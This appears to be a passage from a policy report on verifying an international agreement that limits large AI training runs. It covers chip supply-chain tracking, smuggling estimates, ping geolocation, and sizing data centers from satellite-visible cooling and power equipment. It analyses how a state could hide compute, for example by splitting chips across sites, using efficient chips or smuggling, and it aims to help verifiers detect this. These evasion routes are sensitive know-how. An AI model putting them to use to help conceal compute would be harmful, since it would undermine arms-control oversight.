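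The traffic hashes that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes also preserve evidence. Devices on every cable to the outside world send the verifier only the hashes, while the operator stores the original data. If the verifier later has questions about a particular day, the operator must send that day's data to a secure facility, which checks it against the hashes. Any later change to the data would change its hash, so the facility would detect it.

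But a hash can't be turned back into the data. If the operator loses the originals, the verifier knows only that something crossed the boundary. An agreement would therefore have to treat missing data as a violation, much as Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

The method also requires that data have no other way out of the building, such as a hidden radio link, so somebody has to monitor the site. Even then, the hashes do not directly reveal a run whose results stay inside, and an operator could hide information in the answers a model sends to customers. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to copy a one-terabyte model out of the site in under three days. A site with 50,000 chips could leak a quarter as much. If the verifier could reproduce the model's answers exactly, most of this channel would close.

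### "Launchers don't kill"

Edward Rowny, an American general who helped negotiate SALT II and disliked the result, thought the two sides were counting the wrong things. "Launchers don't kill," he says in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. Warheads do, and the Soviet Union was putting more of them on each missile during the talks.

The same objection applies to chips. As algorithms improve, a developer can train a more capable model on the same hardware without changing an inspector's count. The inspector also can't tell from the count whether the chips' owner used them to develop a medicine or a cyberweapon.

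A limit on warheads or missiles would still have needed a launcher count, even though Rowny was right that such a count missed the growing threat. Lowenthal points out that if the parties had removed missiles but left the silos standing, either could have secretly put missiles back. The number of chips similarly limits how much training a party can do. The party in the worked case has enough chips for at most 31 runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, while a party with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months for one such run. Since the agreement is about declaring runs, the verifier still needs records of what the chips did, and it needs the chip count to know how many chips those records have to cover.

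Records can also reveal a violation too late. Perry warned that a state caught after it had largely developed a new weapon might gain as much as one that was never caught. If inspectors open a log a year after an undeclared run has ended, the developer has had a year to use the model. Keeping records longer makes inspectors more likely to find the run eventually, but finding it sooner requires more frequent checks.

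## Counting chips from factory to data center

Inspectors in the worked case can count the chips at the 20 declared sites, but not chips that never arrived there. To learn how many chips the party should have, the verifier has to follow them from the factory. Only a handful of companies handle the early steps, and companies at every step keep records for commercial reasons.

| Step | Firms | Record or physical sign | Who holds it |
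|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | One for the most advanced type (ASML) | Delivery and servicing of each machine | ASML and the chip factory |
| Logic fabrication | TSMC makes almost all advanced chips | Finished wafers | The factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | Memory stacks shipped | The memory makers |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC, with Amkor, UMC and Intel as alternatives | Packaging wafers, finished chips | The packaging companies |
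| Server assembly | Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo and others | Serial numbers, sales records | The server makers |
| Shipment | Many distributors and resellers | Invoices, customs entries | Sellers and customs offices |
| Installation | Cloud companies and many smaller operators | The chips in their racks, inventories | The operator |

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on round slices of silicon called wafers. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that only the Dutch company ASML makes them. A verifier can use a list of these machines to identify which factories to watch. Scher and Thiergart think tracking such equipment could probably prevent secret chip production for years. But the list would miss factories that use older machines, which Chinese manufacturers have used to make AI processors for Huawei.

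The processors themselves come from logic factories, whose wafer counts are a poor measure of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025. If a factory made slightly more wafers than it reported, a verifier couldn't tell whether the extra ones became AI chips or phone processors. A factory can also record the correct quantity but the wrong customer. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

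### Packaging and memory as second counts

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the two into one unit. TSMC's main packaging method, CoWoS, is also done on wafers. The same four designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM by value in 2025, so these two inputs track the number of AI chips much more closely than logic wafers do.

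Suppose a designer leaves 32,000 H100s out of its reported sales. An H100 has five working memory stacks, and roughly 30 chips of its size fit on a packaging wafer. The unreported chips would have used 160,000 stacks and about 1,100 packaging wafers. To hide them, the designer would need false records from a packaging company in Taiwan and from a memory maker in South Korea or the United States.

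These counts are not exact, because some units fail during packaging and companies keep memory in stock. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimates output of 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, so 1,100 wafers would be less than 1% of one month's output. Public figures are coarser still. Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars, so a price increase can look like an increase in memory.

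A shortage of packaging capacity helps the verifier because, when every slot is taken, a secret order has to displace another customer's. TSMC's chief executive described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" in July 2026, as Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. But the shortage is also pushing chip designers toward other packaging companies, so the verifier will need records from those companies too.

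Chips become harder to follow after packaging. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale is an opportunity to divert it. US authorities have secretly put location trackers in some shipments they considered at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These trackers can't follow the chips once someone takes them out of the box.

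### What open sources can trace

Epoch AI has also used its public sales estimates to work out who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes the method:

1. Start with the estimates of total sales.
2. Assign the chips to owners, using vendors' disclosures and reports of large purchases. Google's own processors count as Google's, for example, and Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's to Chinese customers as a group.
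3. Convert the chips to H100-equivalents.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, then report the median and a range that covers 90% of the results.

Koopmanschap and Barten used this data to see how many chips they could trace through open sources. Of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, 15.7 million (78%) had an identifiable owner. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. They think they could trace much of the remainder with further work, leaving about a million with no known owner, enough for 31 clusters the size of the one in the worked case.

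Knowing who owns the chips is also much less useful than knowing where they are. A company may have its headquarters in one country and its chips in another, and chips that a developer rents from a cloud company count as the cloud company's. Epoch AI's separate catalog of large data centers covered only 15% of the 20.2 million.

In October 2026 Epoch AI added a way to estimate which country the chips are in, using customs records and domestic production data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The total is growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's processors, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of the stock that Koopmanschap and Barten examined.

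Estimates like these are accurate enough to compare countries or large companies, but 32,000 chips are far too few to show up in them. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which had inflated the total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

### Smuggled, Chinese-made and older chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have repeatedly evaded the controls. CSET cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar central estimate of 466,000 chips. Many of these were newer and faster than the H100, so together they equal about 660,000 H100s in computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

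Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations alleged had been diverted or gone missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for claims that might be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the volume each one handled and added an allowance for buyers who bought without a middleman, which gave 700,000.

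The rough agreement between the two results is weaker support than it seems, because both rest partly on guesses about what journalists and prosecutors missed. Epoch AI considers any detection rate from 10% to 80% plausible.

One case closely resembles the verifier's problem. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia later cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Comparing the import record with the inventory revealed a gap of about 50,000, without anyone having to find the missing processors. The gap does not prove that the processors went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

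An on-site inspection by the vendor doesn't guarantee that chips won't be smuggled either. One $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI lists the 2,400 chips among its smuggling cases.

Chinese-made chips are a different problem because Western companies have no sales records for them. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing capacity in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That includes capacity Chinese customers rent from data centers abroad, so an inspector in China would find fewer chips than the estimate suggests. If the party in the worked case made its own chips, the verifier would need access to its factories and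 packaging plants.

Records of older chips are also poor. Scher and Thiergart know of no central system that has tracked the millions of AI chips already in use. Epoch AI is especially unsure how the largest cloud companies divided up Nvidia's output before 2024.

Chips sold before an agreement will become a smaller share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's stock grows at that rate and nobody retires any chips, the older chips will make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. This barely helps a verifier with a fixed threshold, because 32,000 old H100s can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

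### Asking a chip where it is

Sales records show where a chip went, and a location check can show whether it is still there. CSET compared physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, judging whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met all four criteria.

In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away, since the signal travels both ways. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make the signal travel faster.

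The chip signs its reply with a secret key so the server knows which chip has answered. The key is the weak point, because someone who extracts it can have a different chip answer from the approved location. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined state, and expect better-protected ones to take at least two years to develop. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose instead identifying each processor by small physical differences in its hardware. Their prototype recognized up to 100% of processors, but only in small tests.

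CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. CSET still wants inspections as a supplement, particularly to follow up on suspicious results, and warns that pings have serious limitations.

American lawmakers are considering the Chip Security Act, which would mandate chip tracking and accept facility inspections, company attestations or pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could track the chips. Nvidia had already built an optional tool that can indicate which country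 a chip is in, as Reuters reported in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). An attestation is much weaker evidence than a ping because it is only another declaration that someone has to check.

Export officials mainly want to know which country a chip is in, but the verifier in the worked case has to know whether it is at one of 20 particular sites. A country-level check might miss a chip that the party moved to an undeclared site in its own territory. Trusted servers close to each site would narrow the area, since a reply within one millisecond means the chip is within 100 kilometers of the server. Only chips with the feature can reply, and if 32,000 of them stopped, the verifier would know which ones to ask about but not where they were.

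### Why track chips before buildings?

Scher and Thiergart rank chip tracking above searching for secret data centers, mainly because a state could split a large run among small sites. They think a state could hide a data center with 5,000 H100s, which needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. The 32,000 chips in the worked case would fit in seven such sites.

They also point out that AI accounts for less than a fifth of the electricity that data centers use, so a verifier who starts from buildings would make many unnecessary requests for access. States are likely to refuse some of these requests because the sites run classified government networks. A chip registry would avoid many of these requests, and it is easier to set up because there are few chip factories.

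Chips that companies have already sold are the main difficulty for this argument. Monitoring factories cannot reveal a cluster assembled from these chips before the agreement. Such a cluster would be part of what Koopmanschap and Barten call hidden capacity. Scher and Thiergart admit that lost or stolen chips would be hard to find, since from a distance they look like any other computer equipment. They suggest attaching secure location devices to existing chips, but inspectors would have to find the chips first.

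*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes closing this gap with old sales records. Governments would collect several years of records from chip designers, distributors and server makers, then compare them with the clusters owners had declared. International inspectors would check samples. The proposal gives authorities one day to bring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring, ten days for those above 1,000 and 100 days for those above 100.

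Scher and colleagues expect counting chips to help even against secret state projects, because a government will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. That seems reasonable for chips from foreign suppliers, but it is much less reassuring when the chips come from a domestic company that the same government can order to change its records.

Scher and Thiergart's priority is still better for the worked case. They think a search for buildings may be effective if the verifier is only concerned about data centers with more than 50,000 AI chips, but the undeclared cluster in this case is smaller.

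### How 32,000 chips could go missing on paper

To find out whether chips are missing, the verifier has to compare deliveries with what inspectors find. With invented figures in H100-equivalents, the calculation might look like this:

1. Chip designers and server makers have delivered 1,060,000 to buyers in the party's territory.
2. Those buyers have resold 18,000 abroad, and the receiving countries' import records confirm it.
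3. Owners have scrapped 10,000, and inspectors have checked the remains.
4. The party should therefore have 1,032,000.
5. Inspectors count 1,000,000 at the declared sites, which leaves 32,000 unaccounted for.

Comparing totals would not be enough, because chips can take weeks or months to start operating after delivery. If the party's stock grows 2.5 times a year, it gains about 79,000 H100-equivalents in the next month. A one-month delay in installation would produce a gap more than twice as large as the hidden cluster. The verifier needs serial numbers to check whether the particular chips delivered in March are in the racks by June. It also needs statistics to decide how large a gap should count as suspicious.

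The gap may also appear somewhere else, depending on how the party got the chips:

| Source of the 32,000 chips | Where the gap appears | Records the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| The party bought them openly but did not declare them | Between deliveries to the party and the inspectors' count | Serial numbers from chip designers and server makers |
| Smugglers brought them in from another country | In that country, between imports and installed chips | Import records and inventories there |
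| The party made them itself | Between the materials its factories used and their declared output | Wafer, memory and packaging counts, checked by inspectors |
| The party bought them before anyone kept a registry | Perhaps nowhere | Old sales records, if they survive |

If the party used smuggled chips, its own books could still balance. The verifier would have to notice a gap like Megaspeed's in a third country, which may not have joined the agreement. The party could also use fewer than 32,000 physical chips, because Epoch AI's figures imply that one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as about 2.5 H100s. It would then need fewer than 13,000 B200s, or about 1,600 servers with eight chips each.

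## Estimating a data center's size from power, cooling and networking

Inspectors can count chips only where the party lets them in. From outside, a verifier can estimate how many chips a known site could hold by looking at its cooling equipment. Epoch AI has done this for many of the 96 AI data centers in its survey, using satellite images, permits and company documents.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse: cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling equipment is the most useful for judging size because it must be able to remove all the heat the chips can produce.

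*IT power*, the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment, is easy to confuse with *facility power*, which also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses and is typically 20–50% higher. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, has eight buildings with 103 megawatts of IT power each, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. That makes 824 megawatts of IT power, but people often describe the campus as a 1.2-gigawatt site because each building needs about 147 megawatts of facility power.

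### From fans to chips

Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good place to test the method because its owner, SpaceX's AI business, disclosed how many chips the first part of the site contained. The images and most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

1. **Identify the cooling equipment.** Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans on top, while cooling towers have a few much larger fans. An image from September 8, 2025 showed air-cooled chillers.
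2. **Count the units.** There were 121. The research firm SemiAnalysis had counted 119 two weeks earlier.
3. **Convert the count to heat removed.** Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number of fans on a chiller is a good guide to its capacity. It estimated that the 121 chillers could support 200 megawatts, or about 1.65 megawatts each.
4. **Derive the IT power.** Power supplies and lighting also produce heat, so Epoch AI's formula divides the cooling capacity by an overhead. Without any deduction, the IT power is at most 200 megawatts.
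5. **Divide by the power per chip.** A building at Abilene has room for about 50,000 chips of the same generation on 103 megawatts, which is 2.06 kilowatts per chip including its share of servers and network equipment. At that rate, 200 megawatts can run about 97,000 chips.
6. **Convert to H100-equivalents.** Each of these chips counts as about 2.53 H100s, so the total is 246,000.

SpaceX's stock-market filing gives about 110,000 chips, or 278,000 H100-equivalents, so the estimate is 12% too low. If a tenth of the cooling served other equipment, the estimate would fall to about 87,000 chips, which is 21% too low.

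A verifier would not normally know the true value, so an estimate has to be reported with its possible error. A chiller's capacity depends on how it is run, for example on its fan speed. Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity can therefore be as much as twice or as little as half what its model predicts. In practice the errors have been smaller, and Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

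| Error allowed | IT power | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 MW | 97,000 | 246,000 |
| Factor of 1.4 | 143–280 MW | 69,000–136,000 | 175,000–344,000 |
| Factor of 2 | 100–400 MW | 49,000–194,000 | 123,000–491,000 |

Some of the model's estimates have been much closer than a factor of 1.4. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 megawatts. Where Epoch AI could check the model against another figure, such as a chip count, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit those same cases, so the factor of 1.4 is a safer guide for a new site.

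Even a rough estimate can expose a large exaggeration. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling at Colossus 2, despite claims that it had reached a gigawatt. Even if the actual cooling capacity were twice that estimate, it would still be 300 megawatts short of a gigawatt.

The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. The method also fails at Amazon's standard data centers, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

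### The type of chip

The last two steps of the calculation depend on the type of chip, which nobody can see from above. Epoch AI usually infers it from what the site's owner was buying about three months before the building opened. A wrong guess can matter as much as a wrong fan speed, as figures from Epoch AI's survey show:

| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
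|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 810 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

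Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's IT power but only 7% of its computing capacity, mainly because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also assumes that only about 76% of the racks are full. An analyst who thought the site used new Nvidia chips would estimate more than twice its actual computing capacity, even if they counted the cooling fans correctly.

### Could this reveal 32,000 extra chips?

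In the worked case, each of the 20 declared sites holds 50,000 H100-equivalents. If these are all H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each, a site has 65 megawatts of IT power.

Suppose the party secretly adds 32,000 H100s to one site. The site's IT power rises to about 107 megawatts, and a verifier using Epoch AI's method would probably estimate between 76 and 149 megawatts. Even the low end is above the declared 65 megawatts, so the verifier would have a reason to ask questions. Adding the same computing capacity with newer B200s would raise the site's power by only 26 megawatts, to 1.4 times the declared figure, and an estimate at the low end would match the declaration.

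If the party divided the extra chips among all 20 sites, each site would grow by only about 3%, far less than the error in its estimate. Even if the errors at different sites were independent and partly cancelled out, the total across sites would still be uncertain by nearly 8%, or more than 75,000 H100-equivalents. The real uncertainty would be larger because the same wrong assumption about fan speed or chip type could affect every site's estimate.

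Comparing two images of the same site is more sensitive, because the conversion from fans to power matters less when the verifier is only looking for changes. At 1.65 megawatts per chiller, 32,000 H100s would need about 25 new chillers, and the equivalent number of B200s would need about 16. Analysts would notice either addition in a good image. But if the chips were spread over 20 sites, each site would need about one new chiller, and operators may already have that much spare cooling.

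### Substations, turbines and permits

Power equipment provides a separate estimate, with different sources of error. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes an example from Colossus 1, a few miles from Colossus 2. The local utility had published the location of a substation with a planned capacity of 150 megawatts. Images showed a second substation of about the same size, suggesting it could also supply 150 megawatts, and the utility later announced that amount.

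An analyst can find a substation by following overhead transmission lines, but some sites use buried cables. In China and the United Arab Emirates, substations are often inside buildings, which makes the transformers harder to count.

A substation also shows only how much power a site can draw from the grid, and Colossus 1 has gas turbines too. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, estimates 300 megawatts from the grid and 198 megawatts from 12 turbines, or about 500 megawatts in total. Epoch AI estimates 340 megawatts of IT power. If its default multiplier of 1.4 is right, that implies about 476 megawatts for the whole facility, which is within about 5% of Cleanview's total.

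A data center's turbines can be on a different site, or even in a different state. Those for Colossus 2 are across the border in Mississippi. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Colossus 2's cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and its turbines about 900. Both estimates were somewhat below the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI derived from SpaceX's filing.

Data centers in the United States normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators and gas turbines. The applications can include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the capacity of each generator. But a permit describes what a company has asked to install, which can differ from what is on the site. Colossus 1 had permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but by April 2025 an aerial photograph showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and the Federation of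 American Scientists counted 12 in an October satellite image.

Generator capacity can also be a poor guide to a site's size. Backup generators often used to match a data center's peak demand, but Epoch AI finds that this is less and less true of the largest data centers. The gas turbines at Abilene have a combined initial capacity of 360 megawatts, according to permit documents cited by Cleanview. That is less than half the size of the campus.

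Combining several kinds of evidence helps most when they don't share a weakness. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power for a single Abilene building, based on direct reports, cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

### Dating the construction

The verifier also needs to know when a site's capacity became available. A building can look finished before it is operating. At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above on March 24, 2026, but had fewer cars beside them than the two buildings already in use. A month later Oracle, which owns the chips, announced that 200 megawatts were operational, about as much as the first two buildings could use. Epoch AI therefore dated the opening of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. In September, Oracle told investors it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts, or 103 each. For the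 last two buildings, Epoch AI has only an estimate based on how long the earlier ones took.

Developers can also announce construction progress before it happens. In April 2025, the developer Khazna reported that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were unfinished in an image from earlier that month, and that the visible metal frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." Negotiators could avoid this kind of ambiguity by defining construction stages in the agreement.

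Forecasts from images and permits are better, but still off by months. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass a gigawatt of facility power in July 2026. Reaching a gigawatt takes seven buildings at 147 megawatts each, and Epoch AI now dates the seventh to about November 1.

### Which parts are running

Thermal cameras can show whether the cooling equipment is giving off heat. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* describes a drone flight over Abilene in late 2025 that recorded warm heat exchangers all along Buildings 1 and 2. Epoch AI considers Building 2 fully operational only from December 24, so some of the heat may have come from a partly filled building.

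Warm exchangers don't prove that a site is doing AI work, because other computers also produce heat. SynMax, which sells this monitoring, nevertheless treats them as definitive evidence. In December 2025 another vendor, SatVu (2025), released a satellite image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-meter pixels. Warm chillers and transformers distinguished the active parts of the mine from the dormant ones.

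Ordinary satellite images sometimes contain similar clues. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for colored smears on the cooling-tower fans, which show that the blades were moving when the satellite took the picture. It also found water vapor above some towers. These signs are useful in a country where the verifier can't fly a drone, but they don't show how heavily the chips were being used.

A site rarely uses its full capacity. Epoch AI estimates that idle time and maintenance keep average power consumption at 60–80% of capacity. The share can be lower at new sites. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that power and cooling problems took Abilene offline for days at a time in its first winter.

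In the worked case, the declared chips offer 2.16 billion chip-hours in 90 days. If chip use roughly follows power use, the difference between 60% and 80% use is 432 million chip-hours, enough for six runs at the threshold. A verifier who knows only the sites' capacity can't tell whether the chips were idle for those hours. Continuous power readings would reduce this uncertainty, and their pattern may also indicate what kind of work the chips were doing.

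### Why the network matters

A building full of chips can train one large model only if the chips can exchange data quickly enough. In a typical large run, each group of chips works on a different part of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The groups must combine their results before starting the next step.

For a model with a trillion weights, one set of changes takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight. If a training step takes ten seconds and each exchange has to finish within a step, the link between two groups must carry about 1.6 terabits per second.

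Communication within a group is even more demanding. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of it and passes partial results to the others many times during a step. Every 1,000 kilometers of fiber adds a delay of about five milliseconds. One such delay per step hardly matters, but a thousand would add five seconds to each step. Developers of frontier models have therefore packed the chips for a run closely together and connected them with very fast links.

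From outside, the verifier can see a compact layout, with large halls side by side and shared power equipment. Images may also show crews digging a trench for fiber between two campuses. Once workers have filled in the trench, the verifier cannot tell the link's speed from images, and the operator can raise that speed by changing the equipment at either end. The fiber could also be carrying ordinary customer traffic.

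The Federation of American Scientists suggests using construction images of a building's exposed foundations to estimate how many rows of racks it will hold. But even an accurate count of racks would not show how the operator connects them.

An inspector inside could count the switches, check the speed of their ports and follow the cables to see which halls share a network, though the operator could reconfigure the network after the inspector leaves. *Crusoe Abilene Stargate Campus*, an entry in the directory Data Center Map, describes a design for up to 100,000 chips on a single network, about as many as two of the eight buildings at Abilene hold. A satellite image could not show whether the eight buildings form one network or four separate pairs. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, and notes that they may not share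 a network.

### Training across several sites

Epoch AI's analysis of the largest sites by computing capacity cautions that the largest site may not host the largest training run. An operator may divide a data center among many jobs, even if one network connects all its servers. Developers can also link several campuses to train one model. This is uncommon, but they have demonstrated it below the scale of frontier models.

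Campuses that exchange results less often can train a model together over slower links. If each campus in the earlier example trained alone for 100 steps before exchanging results, the required speed would fall from 1.6 terabits to 16 gigabits per second, although the model might learn less from the same amount of computation. A link that slow would be hard to distinguish from a company's ordinary business connections.

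In the worked case, one site can perform at most 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the party could link all 20 sites without losing efficiency, the largest possible run would be about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP. The verifier would therefore have to add up the capacity of every site that might share a run, and could justify leaving one out only by inspecting the network.

### A limit on computation

A good size estimate gives the verifier an upper limit on how much computation a site can do. Abilene has almost exactly as much computing capacity as the party's 20 sites combined in the worked case. On the same assumptions, the site could perform about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, though the verifier should allow for 8-bit training and for error in the chip count.

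An upper limit on a data center's computing capacity can rule out a forbidden training run at a small site working alone. It can't prove that a larger site carried one out, because that site could have used the same capacity to serve millions of chatbot users.

A data center's size also doesn't identify its user. The chips at Colossus 1 belong to SpaceX's AI business, but its competitor Anthropic has used all of the site's computing capacity since an agreement in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The companies made this public, but many other rental arrangements are secret, so the verifier would need contracts or access to the operator's records to find out who is responsible for a run.

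Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because the number, type and power consumption of the chips are hard to extract from them. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that images can't show the chips, but defends their use for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. The results at Colossus 2 support these uses, but give no reason to expect that images could replace a chip count in an agreement where a 3% discrepancy matters.

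### The largest sites and their growth

As of November 2026, New Carlisle had the most IT power of any site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, while Colossus 2 had the most computing capacity. The largest planned site is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

Together, the 96 sites in the survey have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power. Epoch AI estimates that they held 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably at smaller sites, which are harder to find.

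According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at a single site has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since mid-2024. That trend is based on only six records, and the sites planned for 2028 would have about half the power it implies. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, by a factor of 3.3 a year. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

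Computing capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. Very large sites are becoming easier to see, but a cluster just big enough for a forbidden run needs less power and cooling with each new generation of chips. In the worked case, it needs 42 megawatts with H100s and about 26 with B200s. Epoch AI generally includes American sites only if they will reach roughly 100 megawatts.

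## Searching for undeclared data centers

A verifier searching for an undeclared data center has to decide which buildings in a whole country deserve a closer look, whereas an analyst measuring a known one already has its address. The search can fail because nobody notices the hidden site, or because analysts suspect so many hospitals and factories that inspectors never reach it.

### Why false alarms matter

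Suppose the party in the worked case has 10,000 buildings large enough to be worth checking, and one of them holds 32,000 undeclared chips. Satellite image analysts have a 90% chance of flagging the hidden site and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each of the other buildings. These numbers are assumptions, but errors of this size are realistic. For comparison, *Power Plant Classification from Remote Imaging with Deep Learning* (Mommert, Scheibenreif and colleagues, 2021) reports a mean accuracy of 90% for software trained to sort satellite images into ten types of power plant and a background class.

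1. The analysts flag about 1,000 of the 9,999 ordinary buildings.
2. They probably flag the hidden site too, but any one flagged building has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the right one.
3. At 18 inspections a year, the number New START allowed, visiting every flagged building would take about 56 years.

Raising the chance of flagging the hidden site to 100% would barely change this. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would shorten the list to about 100 buildings, which inspectors could visit in less than six years.

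### What a site looks like at four sizes

The number of false alarms depends on how many ordinary buildings resemble the hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how this changes as a facility gets smaller, assuming about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Building | What resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Rows of large chillers or cooling towers | One or more large halls | Other large data centers, big cryptocurrency mines, smelters |
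| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | About 2,000 square meters | Ordinary data centers, cryptocurrency mines, factories, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | A small or mid-size commercial building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses |
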